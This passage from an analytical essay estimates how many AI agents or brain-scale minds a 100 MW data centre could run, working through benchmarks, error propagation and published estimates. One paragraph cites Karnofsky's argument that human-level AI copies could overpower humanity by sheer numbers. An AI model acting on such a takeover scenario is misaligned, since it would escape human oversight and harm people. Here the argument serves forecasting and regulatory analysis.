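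The starting figure also needs checking. Rod Evans, an NVIDIA vice president quoted by TechRadar, says that a customer who contracts for 100 MW will get 93 MW "with a bit of luck". An inspector who used the contracted figure instead of the metered one would estimate that the accelerators received 58 MW when they received 54 MW.

The counts below also assume that every accelerator is working, none is training a model, and the whole site runs one model. All three assumptions would probably be false for a real site.

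### Language-model agents

Artificial Analysis's AgentPerf benchmark found that a megawatt supported 61,400 agents on GB300s and 2,600 on H200s, with DeepSeek V4 Pro writing at 30 tokens a second. The benchmark measured only the power used by the accelerators and their memory, so the inspector has to multiply these figures by the 58 MW that those components draw. Multiplying by the full 100 MW would give 6.1 million agents on GB300s, about 70% too many.

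| | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the facility | 62,000 | 108,000 |
| Agents at 30 tokens a second | 3.6 million | 150,000 |
| Tokens per second, whole site | 107 million | 4.6 million |
| Mind-seconds per second at 8.3 tokens each (run speed 3.6) | 12.9 million | 550,000 |
| Mind-seconds per second at 28 tokens each (run speed 1.1) | 3.8 million | 160,000 |
| Mind-seconds per second at 278 tokens each (run speed 0.11) | 390,000 | 16,000 |

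The same 3.6 million agents could therefore produce as much subjective time as either 12.9 million people or 390,000, depending on how many tokens the law assigns to a subjective second.

The 3.6 million figure also includes agents that are waiting. If each agent writes for 10 of every 14 seconds, about 2.6 million are writing at any moment. The lower figure would apply under a law that counted only minds that are actively thinking.

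Two chips of similar age can give very different counts. At a target of 20 tokens a second, Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt on the GB300 and 3,551 on AMD's MI355X. The 100 MW site would run 5.3 million agents on the first and about 207,000 on the second. Much of this gap may come from software, because Artificial Analysis set up the AMD system itself and said the software for running this model on AMD chips was at an early stage. An inspector who saw recent chips and assumed they performed like GB300s could overestimate the population by a factor of about 26.

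The GB300's lead over the H200 also varies by benchmark. On AgentX, which has longer coding sessions, NVIDIA reports up to 15 times as much throughput per megawatt for the GB300, compared with 24 times as many agents per megawatt on AgentPerf. If the ratio were 15 and the GB300 figure were correct, the H200 site would hold about 240,000 agents.

A different model can change the count even more. In the November 2026 test of the larger Kimi K3, 48 GB300s shared 60 kW and handled one request each. Since the 60 kW covers the whole system, the site's 83 MW of IT power would support about 1,400 such systems. The site would then run about 67,000 sessions at close to 50 tokens a second each, and its total output would fall from 107 million tokens a second to about 3 million.

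All the AgentPerf counts date from June 2026. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a later version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and added several other models, so an inspector would need to match the benchmark result to the model version running at the facility.

### Brain-scale minds

At 700 watts each, 58 MW would power about 83,000 H100s. AI 2027 takes the H100's peak as 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieved 40% of that, the site would perform 3.3 × 10^19 operations a second. Carlsmith's range for the human brain then gives these counts:

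| FLOP/s per mind | Minds at run speed 1 |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.3 million |
| 10^15 | 33,000 |
| 10^17 | 330 |

At a tenth of the reference pace, the central count would be 330,000.

If 8-bit numbers were precise enough, each count would double. But 40% utilization is optimistic, because it is the rate AI 2027 assumes for training, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busier than inference does. Epoch AI assumes 5–30% for running language models, and at 5% the central count falls from 33,000 to about 4,200.

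A faithful emulation may need more computation than Carlsmith's range allows. At the spiking-network level of detail, with 10^18 FLOP/s per mind, the site could run 33 emulations. At the electrophysiology level, with 10^22 FLOP/s per mind, it could run one, taking five minutes to simulate each second.

Powell, in *Condensed energy and channeled brute force*, divides a data centre's power by the 20 watts that a human brain uses, which gives 5 million brains for a 100 MW site. Powell offers this as a comparison of energy use. It can't serve as a count of minds, because that would require chips to do as much thinking per joule as neurons. At 33,000 minds, the site uses about 3,000 watts per mind, 150 times what a brain uses.

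### How the errors combine

So far the inspector has known which chips and which model the site uses. Suppose that the inspector knows neither, and judges the possible errors to be

- a factor of 10 either way for the model's cost per token,
- a factor of 5 for the hardware,
- a factor of 2 for utilization,
- and a factor of 2 for the share of the load that runs minds.

The factor of 5 for hardware covers the gap between the two chips in the example. The GB300 supports 24 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, so each chip is about a factor of 5 from their geometric mean. A factor of 2 for the workload share gives a range of 25% to 100% around a middle value of 50%.

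If every error went the same way, the estimate would be wrong by 10 × 5 × 2 × 2, or 200 times. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, since some will usually be high while others are low. To combine them, the inspector takes the logarithm of each factor, which turns multiplication into addition. On this scale a factor of 10 is 1, a factor of 5 is 0.70 and a factor of 2 is 0.30. Independent errors then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

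√(1² + 0.70² + 0.30² + 0.30²) ≈ 1.29

Since 10^1.29 is about 20, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 20 in either direction. The rule is exact if the logarithm of each error follows a bell curve and all the factors use the same confidence level, such as 90%. Mixing a 90% range for one factor with a 50% range for another would give a total with no clear meaning.

For the 100 MW site, the midpoint on a log scale between 150,000 and 3.6 million agents is about 740,000. If half the load runs agents, the central estimate is 370,000. A factor of 20 either way gives a range from about 19,000 to 7 million. These figures assume that each agent runs at 30 tokens a second. An inspector who doesn't know the speed can't set an upper limit on the count from power alone.

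Suppose the inspector learns that the site runs DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s. Only the two factors of 2 remain as sources of uncertainty, and they combine to a factor of about 2.7. With half the load running agents, the central estimate rises to 1.8 million and the range narrows to between 670,000 and 4.8 million. The upper end is above the 3.6 million calculated earlier because better software could raise the chips' output above the June benchmark.

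Learning about the site narrows the estimate much less for brain-scale minds. The computation needed to run one is uncertain by a factor of 100 either way, and adding the errors in hardware, utilization and workload share raises the total to a factor of about 145. Even if the inspector knew those three exactly, the factor of 100 would remain.

### Which extra reading helps most

The model's cost per token is the most useful single fact for language-model agents, followed by the type of chip:

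| What the inspector learns | Error if learned alone | Error if learned along with everything above it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the power | 20 | 20 |
| The model's cost per token | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| The hardware | 12 | 2.7 |
| The workload share | 18 | 2 |
| Utilization | 18 | Metering error only |

Knowing the utilization alone barely improves the estimate, because the two large errors still dominate. Once the inspector knows the model and the hardware, the same reading cuts the error from 2.7 to 2. Installing detailed chip monitoring would therefore make little sense before finding out which model the site runs.

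The hardware is probably the easiest of the four to establish, since an inspector can check purchase records or walk through the building. For a private model, the figure for compute per token has to come from the developer or from a supervised test.

More accurate electricity metering would make almost no difference at first. The uncertainty over whether accelerators receive 48 or 58 MW is a factor of 1.2, and including it with the other four errors raises the combined uncertainty from a factor of 19.6 to 19.7.

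A trustworthy log of the number of tokens written would be better than any of these readings, because it would replace the estimates of the model's compute per token, the hardware and the utilization. If the log also shows which sessions belong to agents, it gives the workload share too. The remaining error would come from whatever the operator left out of the log.

These readings can't be used to determine how many tokens make up a subjective second. The conventions in use range from 8.3 to 278 tokens, a factor of about 5.8 either side of the geometric midpoint. Counting this range as a fifth error would raise the total error from a factor of 20 to a factor of 32, or from 2.7 to 7.5 for an inspector who knew the model and the hardware. A law can remove this error by setting the number of tokens per subjective second.

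### When the errors are not independent

Operators usually put large models on their newest chips, because older ones can barely hold them. So if the model needs more computation per token than the inspector assumed, the hardware is probably also more efficient than assumed, and the two errors partly cancel. The total error would fall from a factor of 20 to about 3.3 if they always cancelled as far as possible, and rise to 56 if they always reinforced each other.

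Larger models need more computation and also tend to lower utilization, because they leave less memory for sessions. The chips then run smaller batches and do less work per joule. In the Kimi K3 example, the site's output falls 35-fold on the same chips, far more than the factor of 10 allowed for the model alone.

An inspector can also account for utilization twice. AgentPerf's agents-per-megawatt figure already reflects how well the chips were used in the test, so multiplying it by the site's MFU would make the estimate far too low. The utilization error in the calculation above should cover only the difference in utilization between the site and the benchmark.

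The square-root rule also fails when the operator can influence the readings. An operator trying to hide minds would understate the workload share and overstate the energy per token, so the errors would all lower the count. The inspector should multiply the factors instead, which gives 200 at the start and 4 once the inspector has independently confirmed the model and hardware.

When an inspector adds estimates for many sites into a national total, errors specific to each site, such as an unusual amount of idle equipment, will partly cancel. But if the inspector uses the same wrong figure for energy per token at fifty sites, the total will be wrong by the same factor as each site's estimate.

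### Counts based on a training run

Most published counts start from quantities other than power draw. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 estimate, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the computation needed to train a human-level AI. Karnofsky argued that such systems could overpower humanity by their numbers, even if none was smarter than a person. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP/s. The same amount of computation used for training would therefore run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

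Karnofsky describes this as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. The result is a total amount of subjective time, so the number of copies depends on how long each one runs. If the developer had trained the model in 100 days and then ran it on the same hardware, about 1.2 billion copies could run at once, and they would use up the 10^30 FLOP in another 100 days.

Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast and chose values consistent with human-level AI arriving fairly early, around 2036. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the report's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. At the central estimate, the computation he assumes for training would be enough for only about 30 million copy-years. But his training figure is also low, at around the 30th percentile of what one of the report's methods suggested such a system might need,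 and a larger training run would provide enough computation for more copies. Karnofsky says using the report's central assumptions throughout would give a higher figure than his.

Running 300 million copies, the scale Karnofsky described, at 10^14 FLOP/s each would take about 950 facilities of 100 MW using the H100s from the worked example. Hardware available in 2036 should need less power.

Estimates that start from a training run also depend heavily on how the cost of running a model grows with the cost of training it. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Its hardware must then deliver about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Three assumptions about the cost of a mind give very different populations:

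| Assumed cost of a mind | FLOP per mind-second | Minds at run speed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token grows in proportion to training computation, at the ratio for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 12,500 |
| Cost equals Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain | 10^15 | 23 million |
| Cost stays at 600 billion FLOP per token, the top of the range for GPT-5 | 5 × 10^12 | 4.6 billion |

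The rows based on tokens use 8.3 tokens per subjective second. The largest count, 4.6 billion, is about 370,000 times the smallest, 12,500, for the same hardware. The smallest looks far too low, because developers have kept the compute per token well below what the GPT-3 ratio would imply, partly by using mixture-of-experts models. The largest is probably too high, because inference usually uses less of the chips' arithmetic capacity than training does, and a more capable model may need more tokens to do a person's work.

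*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, also starts from training hardware. Amodei writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, and he expects clusters of about that size by 2027. He puts the speed of each instance at roughly 10 to 100 times that of a human. A million instances would then produce between 10 million and 100 million mind-seconds per second, if the speed of absorbing information and acting is a fair measure of subjective time. Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software an instance works with, may limit its speed.

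### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much human work OpenAI's hardware could match. It started from the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents it thought OpenAI was using to run models. At 5–30% utilization, these could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

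A second method, based on usage, provided a check. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus 25% more from business customers' software, GPT-5 would generate about 20 trillion tokens a day. The final calculation blends the two methods and uses a median of 19 trillion.

Dividing that token count by the 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day of human thought gives about 80 million workers. Dividing it by the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needs for eight hours of METR's software tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined these results into a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom, so each end is a factor of about 27 from the geometric midpoint. That is close to the factor of 32 calculated above for an inspector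 who knows only the facility's power and has no fixed token convention.

Epoch AI also makes an estimate based on the computing power of a human brain. Spread over a day, 10^25 FLOP is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for roughly 100,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but the main estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger. A 500-fold gap would require a main estimate of about 50 million.

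Part of the remaining gap arises because the 7 million workers each work eight hours a day, while the 100,000 brains run around the clock. Converted to eight-hour days, the brain-based estimate would be about 350,000 workers, which narrows the gap to a factor of about 20. The rest arises because GPT-5 uses far fewer operations than the estimate for a brain. Even at 278 tokens per subjective second and 600 billion FLOP per token, it needs about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a sixth of Carlsmith's central figure.

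Converting the workers into minds requires the same adjustment. Seven million eight-hour days amount to about 2.3 million minds thinking continuously at the reference pace. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate glosses over how fast the systems run, so we can't use it to work out how many sessions produced the work. The estimate also applies only to tasks the models can already do, and Epoch AI warns against reading it as the number of human jobs OpenAI could fill.

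### A million fast copies

The AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 describes how a leading company might use its hardware at the end of 2027. Its figure of about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed covers only the 6% of the company's computing that runs AI researchers. Other shares would go to training, experiments, generating training data and serving customers.

The forecast calculates speed from memory bandwidth, using a hypothetical inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Reserving another 1.8 terabytes leaves 11 for KV caches, enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens. The chip must read all 16 terabytes of weights and caches at each step, so each session generates 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies.

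At the other extreme, the company could spread each set of weights over ten chips and run only ten sessions on it. The same thousand chips would run 1,000 copies of the model, one per session, at 1,350 tokens a second each. The forecast equates human thought with ten words, or about 13 tokens, a second. By that measure, copies would run at about 3.4 times human speed in the large population and 100 times in the small one. The small population would also produce 93% fewer tokens in total, because each read of the weights would serve so few sessions.

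The forecast's figures for the end of 2027 differ. Its summary gives a million copies at 500 words a second each, or about 670 million tokens a second in total. Its table for the last quarter of 2027 gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each, or 258 million in total. The table averages over the quarter, which may explain some of the difference, since in the forecast the model comes to need much less compute to run that year.

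The hardware assumptions in AI 2027 have been more accurate than one might expect. AI 2027 expected a leading company to use an average of a million H100-equivalents in 2025, and later estimates put OpenAI at 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.743 million a year later. The assumptions about 2027 are far more speculative. The forecast assumes AI systems will speed up their own research until a superhuman model needs only 2 trillion parameters. Without that speedup, the same chips would run fewer or slower copies.

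### A count that starts from electricity

One published count includes a power calculation. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. Its estimate for early 2026 assigns each employee 650 watts, including cooling, and assumes that 10 gigawatts are available worldwide for running language models. Dividing the total power by the power per employee gives 15.4 million employees.

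The same work also makes an estimate from the number of chips. It takes 3.6 million H200-equivalents used for inference, in servers of eight, and assumes that each server generates 1,500 tokens a second after allowing for quiet periods. That is enough for 15 employees per server, or 6.8 million in total. A third estimate divides the AI companies' revenue by the price of an employee's tokens and comes to about 8 million.

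These similar results aren't directly comparable because the methods treat working hours differently. The revenue estimate assumes 160 hours of work per employee each month. The power and chip estimates divide by the output needed while an employee is working, which assumes everyone works at the same time. If the employees worked in shifts spread evenly over the week, the chips could support about 28 million of them instead of 6.8 million.

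The assumed output of 1,500 tokens a second is also generous. It works out to about 190 per H200, while AgentPerf's H200 result was 42. Well-tuned H200s may do better than 42, but *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* also counts no compute for reading input, on the grounds that servers keep earlier input in the KV cache. Agents still process new tool results at every turn, and AgentPerf includes that work.

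### Minds, copies and labour

The published figures use different units as well as different methods:

| Estimate | Inputs | Count | Speed | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022, for about 2036 | Training FLOP ÷ FLOP/s per copy | About 300 million for a year each | Human pace implied | Copies able to do human-level remote work |
| AI 2027, April 2025, for late 2027 | Memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token | 1 million | 50 times human thought | Copies of one model |
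| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Tokens a day ÷ tokens per workday | 7 million | Not stated | Labour, in eight-hour days |
| Epoch AI, brain route, October 2025 | FLOP/s ÷ 10^15 | About 100,000 | Human pace implied | Brain equivalents |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, early 2026 | Power, chips or revenue ÷ cost per employee | 6.8–15.4 million | 100 tokens a second | Labour, in 40-hour weeks |
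| Amodei, for about 2027 | Training hardware reused for inference | Millions | 10–100 times human | Instances of one model |

None of these estimates tests whether the systems are minds. AI 2027 and Amodei come closest to what a regulator would need, because they give both a number of instances and a speed, from which an inspector could calculate mind-seconds. An inspector could do the same with Li and Bye's memory-based range of 33 million to 171 million agents after adding a run speed.

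A labour count is harder to convert. An agent that finishes an hour's programming in six minutes does ten times as much work per hour as a person, but that doesn't show it lives through ten times as much experience. If a developer makes the model more capable without changing its token rate, the number of digital workers rises while the number of sessions and their subjective time stay the same. A quota based on labour would therefore allow fewer sessions each time the models improved.

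The brain route has the opposite weakness. It depends only on whether the hardware could perform as many operations as a brain, not on how much work the system does. A site running ordinary chatbots and a site running emulations would get the same count if they had the same chips.

The token rates behind the estimates are more alike than the headline numbers. The table below scales each one to 100 MW of facility power:

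| Estimate | Count per 100 MW | Tokens per second per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, H200s | 150,000 agents | 4.6 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 154,000 employees | 15 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 1 million workers | 29–42 million |
| Worked example, GB300s | 3.6 million agents | 107 million |
| AI 2027, summary figures | 167,000 copies | 111 million |

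The scaling requires two more assumptions. For Epoch AI's estimate, it assumes 1.1 to 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the range for OpenAI's hardware from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. For AI 2027's estimate, it assumes that 6% of the company's computing uses 6% of its projected 10 gigawatts.

The GB300 site and the company in AI 2027 produce almost the same number of tokens per megawatt, but one has about 21 times as many minds because its agents run far more slowly. The match is partly luck, since AI 2027 assumes a much larger model running on chips that don't exist. The three published estimates differ by a factor of about seven in tokens per second, less than the difference between using H200s and GB300s in the same building.
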